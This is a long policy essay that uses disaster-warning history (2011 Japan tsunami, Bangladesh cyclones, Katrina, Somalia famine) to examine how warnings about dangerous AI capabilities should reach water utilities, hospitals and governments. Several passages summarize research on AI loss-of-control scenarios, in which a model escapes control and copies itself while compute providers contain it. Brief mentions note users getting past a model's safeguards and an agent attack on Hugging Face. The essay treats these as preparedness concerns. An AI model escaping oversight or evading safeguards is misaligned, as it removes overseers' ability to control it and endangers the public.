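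Japan's system was much faster. On March 11, 2011, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued tsunami warnings three minutes after the earthquake. It forecast waves of six metres in Miyagi and three metres in Iwate and Fukushima, based on an initial magnitude estimate of 7.9. The actual magnitude was about 9.0, so the earthquake released around 45 times as much energy as the estimate implied. A three-metre forecast could seem safe to people behind a ten-metre sea wall. The agency doubled its forecast for Iwate after 28 minutes and raised it again later, but by then many people had lost power or stopped listening. About 18,500 people died or went missing. Most people in danger did leave, and nobody knows how many of the victims stayed because of the first forecast.

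The agency has since changed its first warnings for very large earthquakes. If it can't yet estimate the earthquake's size reliably, it describes the expected waves as "huge" and gives heights later. Early tests of an AI model can also underestimate what it can do, because testers who spend longer on a model often get more out of it. Developers should therefore report an early result as the minimum the model can do.

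When Typhoon Haiyan approached the Philippines in November 2013, the forecast was good. The weather agency warned of a storm surge of up to seven metres, and the president went on television the night before to urge people to leave. Many in the city of Tacloban didn't know what a storm surge was. They prepared for wind and rain, and survivors later told researchers that they would have run if someone had said "tsunami". More than 6,000 people died, including some who did what officials asked and drowned in shelters that flooded. A warning that "the sea will cover the ground floor of your house" would have been accurate, which "tsunami" was not, and much harder to misunderstand than "storm surge".

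### Bangladesh's cyclone programme

In November 1970, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Forecasters had seen it coming, but few people on the coast received a warning they could use. After independence, the government and the Red Cross set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme. Forecasters send warnings by radio to teams of volunteers, who live in the villages they serve. The volunteers raise flags, go round with megaphones and help people to shelters. The programme now has more than 70,000 volunteers.

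A cyclone in Bangladesh still killed about 140,000 people in 1991. Many people had heard the warning, but there were far too few shelters. *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Bern et al., 1993) reports a survey of survivors' households in which 22% of people who didn't reach a brick or concrete building had died, while everyone who reached one lived. The country then built thousands more shelters. Cyclone Sidr, another very strong storm, killed about 3,400 people in 2007, and Cyclone Amphan killed fewer than 30 in Bangladesh in 2020.

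The programme is only part of the reason deaths fell, since storms differ and forecasts, roads and embankments also improved over those 50 years. Still, the deaths in 1991 are useful evidence of what each part of the programme contributes. Bangladesh already had the volunteers then, but the death toll came down only after they had somewhere to send people. A system that tells every water company about a flaw, without a fix the company can install, is in roughly the same position as Bangladesh in 1991.

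### What people do when they hear a warning

Researchers have found that people who receive a warning rarely panic and much more often delay, yet officials sometimes hold back warnings for fear of panic. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed more than 200 studies in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990). They found that people who hear a warning have to understand it, believe it and decide that it applies to them. In the process, people nearly always try to confirm the warning by ringing a relative, turning on the television or checking what the neighbours are doing.

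Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry describe the next step in their Protective Action Decision Model (2012). Once people accept that the threat is real and concerns them, they look for something they can do about it. They compare the options by how well each would work and how much money, time and effort it would take. People who can't find an option they can manage tend to look for more information or do nothing. Most of this research comes from interviews after floods, hurricanes and chemical accidents in the United States, and people don't always remember their reasoning accurately. A company also decides differently from a family, though a security manager has to answer much the same questions.

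Suppose an engineer at a small water company receives an email from an AI developer she has never dealt with, telling her to change the settings on a piece of equipment immediately. The email looks like an attack, so if she is good at her job, she won't act until she has checked it with someone she trusts. In December 2026, she would have found the experts contradicting one another. She also has to find out whether the company owns the equipment, which may mean driving to a pumping station. If the only advice is to install an update that would void the manufacturer's warranty, she may well do nothing.

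So the notice should come from, or at least through, a body she already knows. For American water companies, that could be WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing centre. In *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, WaterISAC promises members any information they can act on.

Some new bodies also offer practical help. More than 100 water systems have contacted the Water Watch Center since it opened in August (Teale, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*, 2026). That is a decent start for a few months, but it is about 0.2% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States. In October the government also started offering free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals (Geller, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*, 2026).

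### Finder, coordinator, defender

Within minutes of the 2004 earthquake, staff in Hawaii phoned the state's civil defence office, the US Pacific Command and the Navy, because their procedures listed those offices. Developers also call the people they already know. In the spring of 2026 they contacted senior officials, bank chiefs and technology companies, while CISA got a briefing but no access to the model.

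The most detailed proposal for getting warnings to those who must act predates Mythos by almost two years. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts and designed a system for reporting dual-use capabilities, which people could use to cause serious harm or to defend against it. They modelled the system on how security researchers report software flaws.

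The process starts when a finder discovers the capability. The finder is usually the developer, but can be an outside evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder fills in a standard form and sends it to a coordinator, ideally a government office with a legal mandate. The law would protect whistleblowers, set deadlines and require developers to report.

The coordinator then triages the reports by checking what kind of danger each one describes, how serious it is and who should deal with it. Reports from known experts get reviewed first. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an office of 15 people with an annual budget of $8 million could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. At 1,000 reports, each person would deal with about 67, which seems manageable if most are routine.

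Finally, the coordinator passes serious reports to "defenders". Each type of danger has a working group led by an agency that knows the field, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons. The whole group receives the report at once, so agencies don't have to work out whom else to call. Reports of a threat to hundreds of lives or more go to the National Security Council. If no agency is responsible for the problem, as with a model that can copy itself, the coordinator keeps it until one is.

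In the worked example, a developer finds during training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells CISA, which checks the result and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws across several sectors. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little because the flaws are gone.

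The example's account of the agencies is sound, but it moves too quickly from finding flaws to fixing them. By late May 2026, maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The working groups can include private companies, so a water company might have a representative, but it would still need someone to fix the flaws.

### How the 2026 clearinghouse compares

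Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the US government launched in July, collects reports of software flaws that people have found with AI. It superficially resembles this design, but it doesn't collect reports that a model has become able to do something dangerous. K&L Gates notes that early access to frontier models runs separately, under another part of the June order.

| | Coordinated disclosure, as proposed | Gold Eagle, as far as is public |
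|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Evidence that a model has a dangerous capability | Software flaws found with AI |
| Dangers covered | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear and others | Cyber only |
| Reporting | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for others | Voluntary |
| Coordinator | One expert office | Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department |
| Recipients | Agencies and companies in working groups | Software makers, agencies and operators |
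| Duty to fix | None stated | None |

A developer might find that its model can attack industrial controllers in general before identifying any specific flaw. Gold Eagle has no obvious place for such a report. December's cryptography finding also fits it badly, because no single software maker can fix a weakness in the underlying mathematics.

The clearinghouse is closer to the people who repair software than the 2024 proposal is. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes several experts who thought it could help by telling operators which patches matter and what to do when they can't install one, but who were less impressed by its other functions. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security pointed out that it can prevent duplicate scanning only among participants. She also said the Carnegie Mellon centre that processes the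 reports had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports might wait for weeks or months.

Others objected to Treasury's leading role. Banks were among the first users of Mythos, so Treasury had a reason to be involved, but it lacks CISA's long relationships with software maintainers. Alex Stamos, a security executive, wanted the government to restaff CISA instead of building something new. He is probably right about where the expertise was, though rebuilding CISA would have taken longer than the six weeks between the order and the launch.

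Companies also need a reason to take part. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* (GovCIO Media & Research) that it was unclear what legal protection they would get, especially for reporting a flaw that has no fix. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about threats, but *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) warned in early September that the law would expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it. According to SC Media, Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order anyone to make them.

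### Why officials keep the list short

Almost everything so far argues for telling more people. Officials have four serious reasons to tell fewer.

Classification is one obstacle. The June order makes the NSA's tests of models secret, and most water companies employ nobody with a security clearance. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, reports that Axios described the NSA's oversight of unreleased models as working like "a secret regulatory regime". Secrecy can also make the danger harder to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who tests whether a model can work out classified nuclear information might be committing a crime.

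People who receive a warning early could also use it to trade. The conflicting messages about cryptography unsettled traders for several days. Anthropic and OpenAI published their explanation on a Saturday, when stock exchanges were closed, but people trade bitcoin all week. Its price rose by about 3% and fell back by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Anyone who had known the wording a day earlier could have made money from it. If a thousand operators are on the list to be warned, staff at any of them could trade on the news.

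Attackers also read notices, and experts quoted by Cybersecurity Dive said that hackers can now use AI to write an attack within minutes of learning about a flaw. Collecting flaws in one place adds another risk, because anyone who broke into Gold Eagle's database would get all of them. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time to prepare only if hostile groups don't know about a capability or can't get a model that has it. Once the capability is widely available, secrecy protects very little, and the case for telling everyone becomes much stronger.

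The last reason is that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a notice, a notice sent to ten recipients stays secret about 90% of the time, and one sent to 200 only about 13% of the time. The 1% figure is invented, but not unduly pessimistic. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations, and an outside group reportedly had access from launch day, according to the newsletter *Mythos breached, Merz's ultimatum, OpenAI EMEA, Nicosia*.

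### Allied governments

Foreign governments are often on nobody's list of people to warn, as Sri Lanka was before the 2004 tsunami. In April 2026, Politico asked eight European cyber agencies whether they had been in contact with Anthropic about Mythos, and only Germany's had, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. A spokesperson said the German agency had been in touch with the company a few weeks before the announcement, but it had not tested the model. Britain was much better placed because UK AISI had already tested it.

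The European Commission was still trying to get information and access at the end of May, when its officials planned to visit San Francisco, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). On June 1, 55 days after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, would join Project Glasswing. OpenAI had been quicker to offer the Commission access to one of its models, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

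Eleven days after the news about ENISA, Anthropic switched off its two newest models because of US export controls against foreign users. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of the models, and that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that Europeans shouldn't read this as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He may well be right, but a European hospital that relies on an American model still has to plan for losing it without notice.

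Washington has some reason for caution, since every additional government it tells could leak the secret. But criminals who break into a hospital's software in Lyon can often use the same method in Ohio. Even the 2024 proposal covers only American companies, law and agencies, although it suggests sharing information with trusted partners such as the Five Eyes. A developer could at least tell allied cyber agencies which products to watch, without giving them the model or the method.

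### Tiered notices

A tiered notice is a form of the differential disclosure that Kolt and colleagues propose, with some groups also told earlier than others. Intelligence agencies have long done something similar with "tear lines". The writer puts a less secret version at the bottom of a report so that the recipient can detach it and pass it on. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which labels information red for named people only, amber for the recipient's organisation and often its clients, green for the wider community, and clear for everyone.

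In the invented Tarn gateway example, the developer would first tell the manufacturer and one government agency everything about the flaw, including the method of attack. Once a fix was nearly ready, it would give the product's name and the release date to allied cyber agencies and to bodies such as WaterISAC, so that they could staff their phones. Water companies would receive instructions on the day the fix came out. The developer would publish the method of attack months later, after most water companies had installed the fix.

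In 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky privately warned a small group of software makers about a flaw he had found in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. They worked in secret for months and released their patches together on July 8. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the details for a month, but one of them worked out the flaw in 13 days, and a security company accidentally published a full explanation. Attack code followed within days, when many networks were still unpatched. Even so, the secrecy gave the software makers several months to write patches and everyone else nearly two weeks to install them.

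A developer should expect the outer tiers to have even less time now, because AI can compare old and new software far faster than a person can. The developer should set a date for each tier to learn more, and bring all the dates forward if the secret gets out. Without dates, people in the inner tier have little reason to tell anyone else, because they get blamed for leaks.

Tiers also tend to favour organisations that are already well connected. Large banks and software companies are warned early, while a rural water company hears last even though it needs the longest to respond. The developer can correct this a little by assigning organisations to tiers according to how long their repairs take, not how well it knows them. It can't do much for companies that appear on no list, which in the United States may include thousands of small water systems, some with a single part-time operator. The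 most reliable way to reach them is probably a phone call from the state official who already inspects their water.

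## Plans, staff and exercises in place before the warning

When a state inspector phones a small water company about a dangerous flaw, the operator needs to know already whether he may cut off remote access that night, and who will drive out to run the pumps if he does. New Orleans had the same problem on a much larger scale when Hurricane Katrina hit in August 2005. The forecasts were excellent, and officials had rehearsed for a very similar storm a year earlier, but nobody had found enough drivers for the city's buses.

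### Hurricane Pam

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees that would trap floodwater inside the city. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for Louisiana and turned away at the last moment. The near miss prompted the state's emergency planners to apply to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in August 2000 for money to plan for a direct hit. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on Katrina, FEMA didn't respond at first, a contractor then gathered information in "starts and stops", and money for an exercise didn't come through until March 2004.

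The exercise took place in Baton Rouge that July, with more than 300 people from federal, state and local government and from volunteer groups. Researchers at Louisiana State University designed an imaginary slow hurricane called Pam, of Category 3 on a scale that runs to 5. FEMA's announcement, *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), describes a scenario in which the storm surge topped the levees and the hurricane destroyed 500,000 to 600,000 buildings. The planners assumed that 300,000 people would stay behind, more than 60,000 would die and 97% of communications would fail.

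The Pam exercise correctly predicted the flood but greatly overestimated deaths. Official counts for Katrina range from about 1,400 to just over 1,800, lower than predicted partly because far fewer people stayed than the planners had assumed. Officials didn't underestimate the danger. Two days before Katrina arrived, FEMA predicted in its briefing slides that the storm would be worse than the one in Pam.

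With only about six weeks to prepare, Louisiana's planners used the exercise to write their plan, whereas planners usually write a plan first and then test it. FEMA thought the proposal cost too much, so the planners cut six subjects, including evacuation before the storm. FEMA's reasoning was sensible enough, since earlier plans covered evacuation and hardly anyone had planned for the aftermath. The contractor produced a 120-page draft in August 2004. The next workshop was due in September, but FEMA postponed it because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel.

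A workshop on transport finally met in late July 2005. Participants said they were "less than 10% done" with planning for buses and passengers. The city's emergency chief told them that New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The group drew up a timeline that put 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before landfall, ready to move survivors afterwards, but no level of government arranged the buses or drivers. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on August 27, two days before the storm.

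The participants also disagreed about what Pam required of them. Some local officials saw it as a contract for FEMA to bring food, water and ice. The contractor saw it as a guide that state and local officials would turn into detailed plans of their own. Walter Maestri, the emergency director of Jefferson Parish (parishes are Louisiana's counties), expected federal help within two or three days, but he said substantial relief took 11 days.

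### The forecasts and the evacuation

According to the House report *A Failure of Initiative*, forecasters predicted on the night of Friday, August 26 that Katrina would come ashore at Buras, 65 miles from New Orleans. They made that forecast 56 hours before landfall and were off by only about 20 miles. On Saturday evening the director of the National Hurricane Center phoned the governor and the mayor to make sure they understood how serious the storm was. On Sunday morning the local weather office warned that "most of the area will be uninhabitable for weeks".

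If officials had waited for Friday night's forecast before acting on Pam's timeline, they would have had six hours to position 600 buses, which could have carried 30,000 people in one trip at 50 seats each. Positioning that many buses in six hours is possible only if someone has already signed the contracts and trained the drivers.

The evacuation by car went very well. Louisiana had revised its plan after earlier traffic jams, so residents of the coastal parishes left first, and traffic leaving the city used both sets of lanes on the main highways. State officials had improved the plan again after Pam by adjusting traffic lights and stopping roadworks. About 1.2 million people left in the 48 hours before landfall. Officials knew their roles in the plan, and the evacuees used their own vehicles.

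It could do little for people without a car. In its emergency plan, the city put their number at about 100,000 and promised them transport. At about 11 on Sunday morning, 19 hours before the expected landfall, Mayor Ray Nagin ordered everyone to leave. City buses then took people only as far as the Superdome, a stadium inside New Orleans. At least one nursing home couldn't find drivers by that time. More than 70,000 people stayed in the city.

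At 9 on Saturday morning, Plaquemines Parish, on the coast, ordered its residents to leave. Deputies went door to door the next day. The sheriff estimated that 97% or 98% of residents left, and three people died there. The parish is small and very exposed, so its residents may have needed less persuading, but the deputies also looked for people who needed help and whom a highway plan would miss.

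Lack of a car was only part of the problem. An analysis of where the dead lived found that poor neighbourhoods had roughly their expected share of the deaths, and many victims had left cars in their driveways. Some older residents had stayed home through earlier hurricanes and expected to do so again. Joan Brunkard and colleagues later found that about half of Louisiana's dead were 75 or older. Buses would have saved some of them, but others needed an ambulance or a neighbour who could persuade them to leave.

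Even the unfinished drafts helped. Rescuers used Pam's method of taking people from flooded houses to dry ground, where other crews were to collect them for medical checks. But nobody had finished the transport part of the plan, and many survivors waited for days on dry ground without food or water.

### What has to exist beforehand

The House Select Committee found failures at every level of government. The homeland security secretary had the power to tell agencies to send help without waiting for requests, but didn't use it. FEMA lacked trained staff. The committee wrote that officials seemed to be "waiting for the disaster that fit their plans". Democratic leaders had boycotted the committee, which left Republicans judging a Democratic governor and mayor. But the Republicans also criticized their own party's administration, and the Senate's bipartisan report, *Hurricane Katrina*, also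 found that officials had neglected many of Pam's lessons.

The table sets five things that New Orleans needed beside what a hospital would need before an AI developer's warning arrived.

| What has to exist | New Orleans, August 2005 | A hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | The mayor, who gave the order 19 hours before landfall | Someone on call, day or night, who may take systems offline |
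| Legal authority | The city had it, but the mayor was reportedly still asking lawyers about liability on Saturday | Legal advice on shutdowns, obtained in advance |
| Trained staff | Too few bus drivers | Nurses who have worked a shift with paper records |
| Supplies | 9,792 ready meals at the Superdome, for a crowd that passed 20,000 | Offline backups and spare equipment |
| A plan tested by its users | Pam left out evacuation before landfall | A drill that includes the night staff and the software supplier |

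A hospital that waits for the warning before it starts planning will probably finish too late. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, an emergency plan usually takes up to eight months to write, and training people on it takes another six to twelve. Planning and training could therefore take 14 to 20 months, while most estimates of how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones run from three months to a year. A hospital can write a two-page plan in a week, and should do so if it has no plan.

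### Early proposals for AI emergencies

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would detect and handle three emergencies: an AI system that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and users who get around a model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. In the first scenario, worried employees at the developer don't know whom in government to call. The paper's ten recommendations include a staffed hotline, regular interviews with developers' employees, government auditors inside the companies, an AI emergency unit, response plans with set conditions for activating them, regular drills and a clear division of duties between agencies.

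The government has adopted parts of this. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told CISA to update its cyber incident playbooks to cover AI systems, and in the June 2026 order it assigned the NSA to decide which models need special handling. The draft SAFE AI Act would add something like the auditors. No public document appears to specify which agency would take charge if a model escaped its developer's control, although the unpublished framework might.

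Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, wrote two reports on that last danger in 2025. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argued for planning a response and outlined how to begin. Elika Somani and colleagues described procedures in more detail. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says the Somani report covers how to detect a loss of control, whom to alert and how to contain the system. Companies that rent out computing power would watch for signs that an AI was copying itself, and could cut off the hardware it was using.

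The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed, to a limited extent, why plans, staff and exercises need to be in place before a warning. Before cutting off hardware, the company that owns it needs to know who may give the order and whether its other customers could sue.

### Planning by capability

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments plan around what they would need to be able to do across many different emergencies, because it is hard to know which emergency to plan for. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic headed Britain's list from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not account for COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms.

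The researchers first build a varied set of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three questions give eight combinations of answers, and they look for a scenario to fit each one. They end up with just under 30 scenarios in total.

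Next they list what a government might do. Each response capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment, which could mean cutting off public access to it. They listed 65 capabilities and rated 13 against the scenarios, asking five things about each:

1. Does the scenario call for it?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?
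4. How much would it help, on a scale of 1 to 3?
5. How much harm would using it do to others, on a scale of 1 to 3?

A government then picks a rule for choosing among the capabilities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability earns a point for each scenario that calls for it, provided it helps at least partly (rated 2 or 3) and does less than severe harm (rated 1 or 2). If cutting off access to a model earned a point in 14 of 28 scenarios, it would score 50%. The question about harm matters because a cutoff can also affect defenders, as when the June export controls took Anthropic's newest models away from them too.

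Two capabilities ranked highest under nearly every rule: getting a government's own institutions moving, and acting jointly with other countries. Mengesha and colleagues take this as a sign that governments could start before agreeing on how likely each danger is. But under a rule that counted only actions able to alter the course of a crisis, getting institutions moving scored 4%, about one scenario in 28, while containing a model's deployment ranked first with 32%. New Orleans shows the same difference, because officials there ran their conference calls well, but the outcome for people without cars depended on having a bus with a driver.

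The ratings also suggest that governments can improvise very little. Only one of the 13 capabilities was generally available without preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with 11 of them might still fail.

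The researchers call all these numbers tentative. They rated the capabilities themselves, none more than twice, and left 52 unrated for lack of time. They also assumed a generally competent government and didn't check which capabilities any real government has, which matters when an agency like CISA has lost a third of its staff. The method leaves out triggers, so a government can use it to decide what to have ready but not when to pay for the expensive parts.

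Britain could already use the method in its National Capabilities Assessment. In 2026 the assessment examined all 23 of the country's emergency-response capabilities, and outsiders or colleagues acting as critics challenged the results for the first time. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody is responsible for working out what AI emergencies would require across departments. They recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts at developers, suppliers and allied regulators would take part. Both steps are cheap, and neither depends on the group's ratings being right.

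### China's emergency-response system

China has a general system of this kind and has begun to add AI to it. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, containment and rescue, and rebuilding. In February 2025 a new national plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something to monitor and prevent. That September a standards committee, TC260, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

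Zhang and colleagues point out that China's existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. A company must register a public-facing model and pass a security assessment before offering it, but the assessment doesn't have to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon. They propose adding such tests to registration and requiring each developer to maintain a safety policy. The policy would name dangerous capabilities that the developer's current model hasn't reached and the safeguards it will add when a model reaches them. The policy would belong to the prevention phase and the tests to early warning.

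The proposal fits the Chinese system well, but it has the same weakness as safety policies elsewhere: developers write the policies and can change them. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 companies that promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024 hadn't published one, including all three Chinese signatories they looked at. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. A legal requirement would help with this, but it would do less for the last two phases, when somebody has to shut a model down and repair the damage. Zhang and colleagues say those phases need separate arrangements.

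Chinese regulators' response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026 gives some idea of how quickly they can act. The agent had spread rapidly through technology companies and local governments. Officials warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and in March central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned firms. This was much easier than responding to a capable model used by criminals, because the state controlled many of OpenClaw's users and could tell them to stop.

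### Government exercises

The first American government exercise on an AI security incident took place in June 2024. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia, practising how to share information about an attack. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* explains that CISA meant to use the lessons in a playbook for handling such incidents together. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It sets out what companies can report and what CISA will do with the information, but it is voluntary.

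The 2026 exercises have mostly been for more senior people. RAND runs a series called "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work), in which participants play the president's top national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions in which 119 participants, including senior officials, faced a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

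RAND's European branch, UK AISI and the Canadian institute Mila held three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes the scenario, in which criminals use a government-backed model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. Ministers have some power over its developer, but that power becomes useless in the second round, when a rival releases an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download. The scenario is realistic in showing how briefly a government can rely on controlling one company.

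Some events with similar names had other purposes. On April 27, 2026, the US Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for an AI exercise. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes its aim as speeding up the adoption of AI for cyber defence. Developers have also been preparing for their own worst cases, as *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October.

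The effects of the 2026 exercises are harder to trace than their attendance. The playbook that followed the 2024 exercise remains the clearest result of any of them. A minister who has spent an afternoon with FlowGPT may well decide faster in a real crisis, which is valuable even if no document changes. But an official playing a minister can order hospitals to disconnect their systems without learning that the drug cabinets won't open, because no night nurse is there to say so. Pam at least included parish officials, and someone from the city told the transport workshop about the missing drivers. An organiser could find similar problems cheaply by inviting two hospitals and a water company, and could then publish what each participant promised to fix and by when.

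### Whether plans go stale

A common objection is that plans for unfamiliar dangers soon go out of date, and Mengesha and colleagues provide good evidence for it. In the mid-2000s the US government based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and the list's structure stayed the same long after the threats had changed. AI changes faster than terrorism did. A plan written in 2024 around a chatbot that gives bad advice about viruses would have been little use against hundreds of AI agents attacking a company.

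The usual reply is that capabilities useful in many emergencies are worth having even if nobody can predict which emergency will happen. Louisiana's highway plan would have worked for any large hurricane, and probably for a chemical leak. A hospital that can run for three days on paper records can cope with an AI-assisted attack, ordinary ransomware or a supplier's faulty update.

The reply also changes the cost–loss calculation. Suppose a hospital should pay for paper-records training if the chance of a long computer outage this year is above 5%. A 3% chance of an outage from an AI-assisted attack doesn't justify the training on its own. But if other causes have an independent 10% chance of producing one, the total is about 12.7%, and the hospital should pay even if it thinks the AI developer is exaggerating.

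General capabilities also decay, though more slowly, as trained nurses leave and emergency contacts change jobs. Short, regular drills are the obvious remedy, and they would also show when a plan no longer fits the newest models.

Some dangers also need specific tools that paper records can't replace. In the pilot ratings, the capabilities required only by the worst scenarios were all ways of containing an AI system, by cutting off its computing power, the model itself, its deployment or the infrastructure around it. These are few enough for a government to prepare each one in advance, starting by deciding who may order a data centre to switch off its machines and how the operator can check that the order is genuine.

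## Why officials delay, and how triggers agreed in advance can bind them

An official can have a tested plan, trained staff and legal authority, believe a warning, and still wait. Suppose she could spend $40 million now helping small water companies replace equipment that a new AI model can break into. If she spends it and no attack comes, the accounts will show that she approved the expense. If the spending prevents an attack, nobody will know. If she waits and an attack comes, she can point out that a dozen other offices had the same warning.

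In *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, Bailey (2012) found much the same reasoning in interviews with 30 people who worked for donor governments, aid agencies and famine warning services. Donor officials mainly feared releasing money for a crisis that never happened. They recognised the opposite risk, paying too late, but gave it less weight, because a wasteful decision was easy to trace to one person and could damage that person's career.

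In the aid agencies, often no one took responsibility for acting on a warning. Local staff emailed the warning to headquarters and felt they had done their part, while the person who received it might get 100 emails a day. One interviewee complained that there was no record of whether anyone had made a decision. In Kenya in 2011, agencies put off acting partly because they hoped the next rains would be better. Staff at another agency were slow to raise the alarm because they thought an emergency response would overspend their budget. They didn't know that the agency's rules would have prevented this.

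Waiting is sometimes right, as the cost–loss test shows, but officials and elected politicians may also delay to protect their careers. According to a summary by the research service GSDRC, Chatham House's final report on famine warnings concluded that governments would change only if they expected a political reward for reducing the risk and a penalty for failing to.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether US voters reward disaster spending. They compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, adjusting for each county's usual voting, the national mood and disaster damage.

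When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. The $15 is an average, and the next project would probably return less, since governments tend to start with the most urgent ones. But even a return a third as large would mean the government was spending far too little on preparedness.

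Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and gave no detectable credit for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending produces shared benefits, so we can't tell from the study whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them. This is discouraging for cybersecurity, because few patients will notice that their hospital has replaced its remote-access equipment.

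*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on it, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and said they would reward candidates for it. Many respondents brought up prevention before anyone asked about it, which suggests they weren't just trying to sound responsible. Ballot measures to pay for prevention also passed as often as other measures.

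Both findings can be true, because relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, whereas few people hear about a new flood wall. Voters may therefore favour prevention without knowing who paid for it. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention, so they never find out that it might win votes.

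A disaster can make preparedness popular for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% called flood protection the top concern. The questions differed, but a fall that large probably reflects a real change. Governments that want to commit themselves to future preparations should therefore do so soon after a frightening incident.

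### Somalia, 2010 to 2011

In August 2010 the US government-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) forecast poor rains in east Africa. It warned that herders in southern and central Somalia were likely to become extremely short of food, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). Over the next 11 months FEWS NET and a United Nations unit issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to donors and agencies. In March 2011 they warned specifically of famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012).

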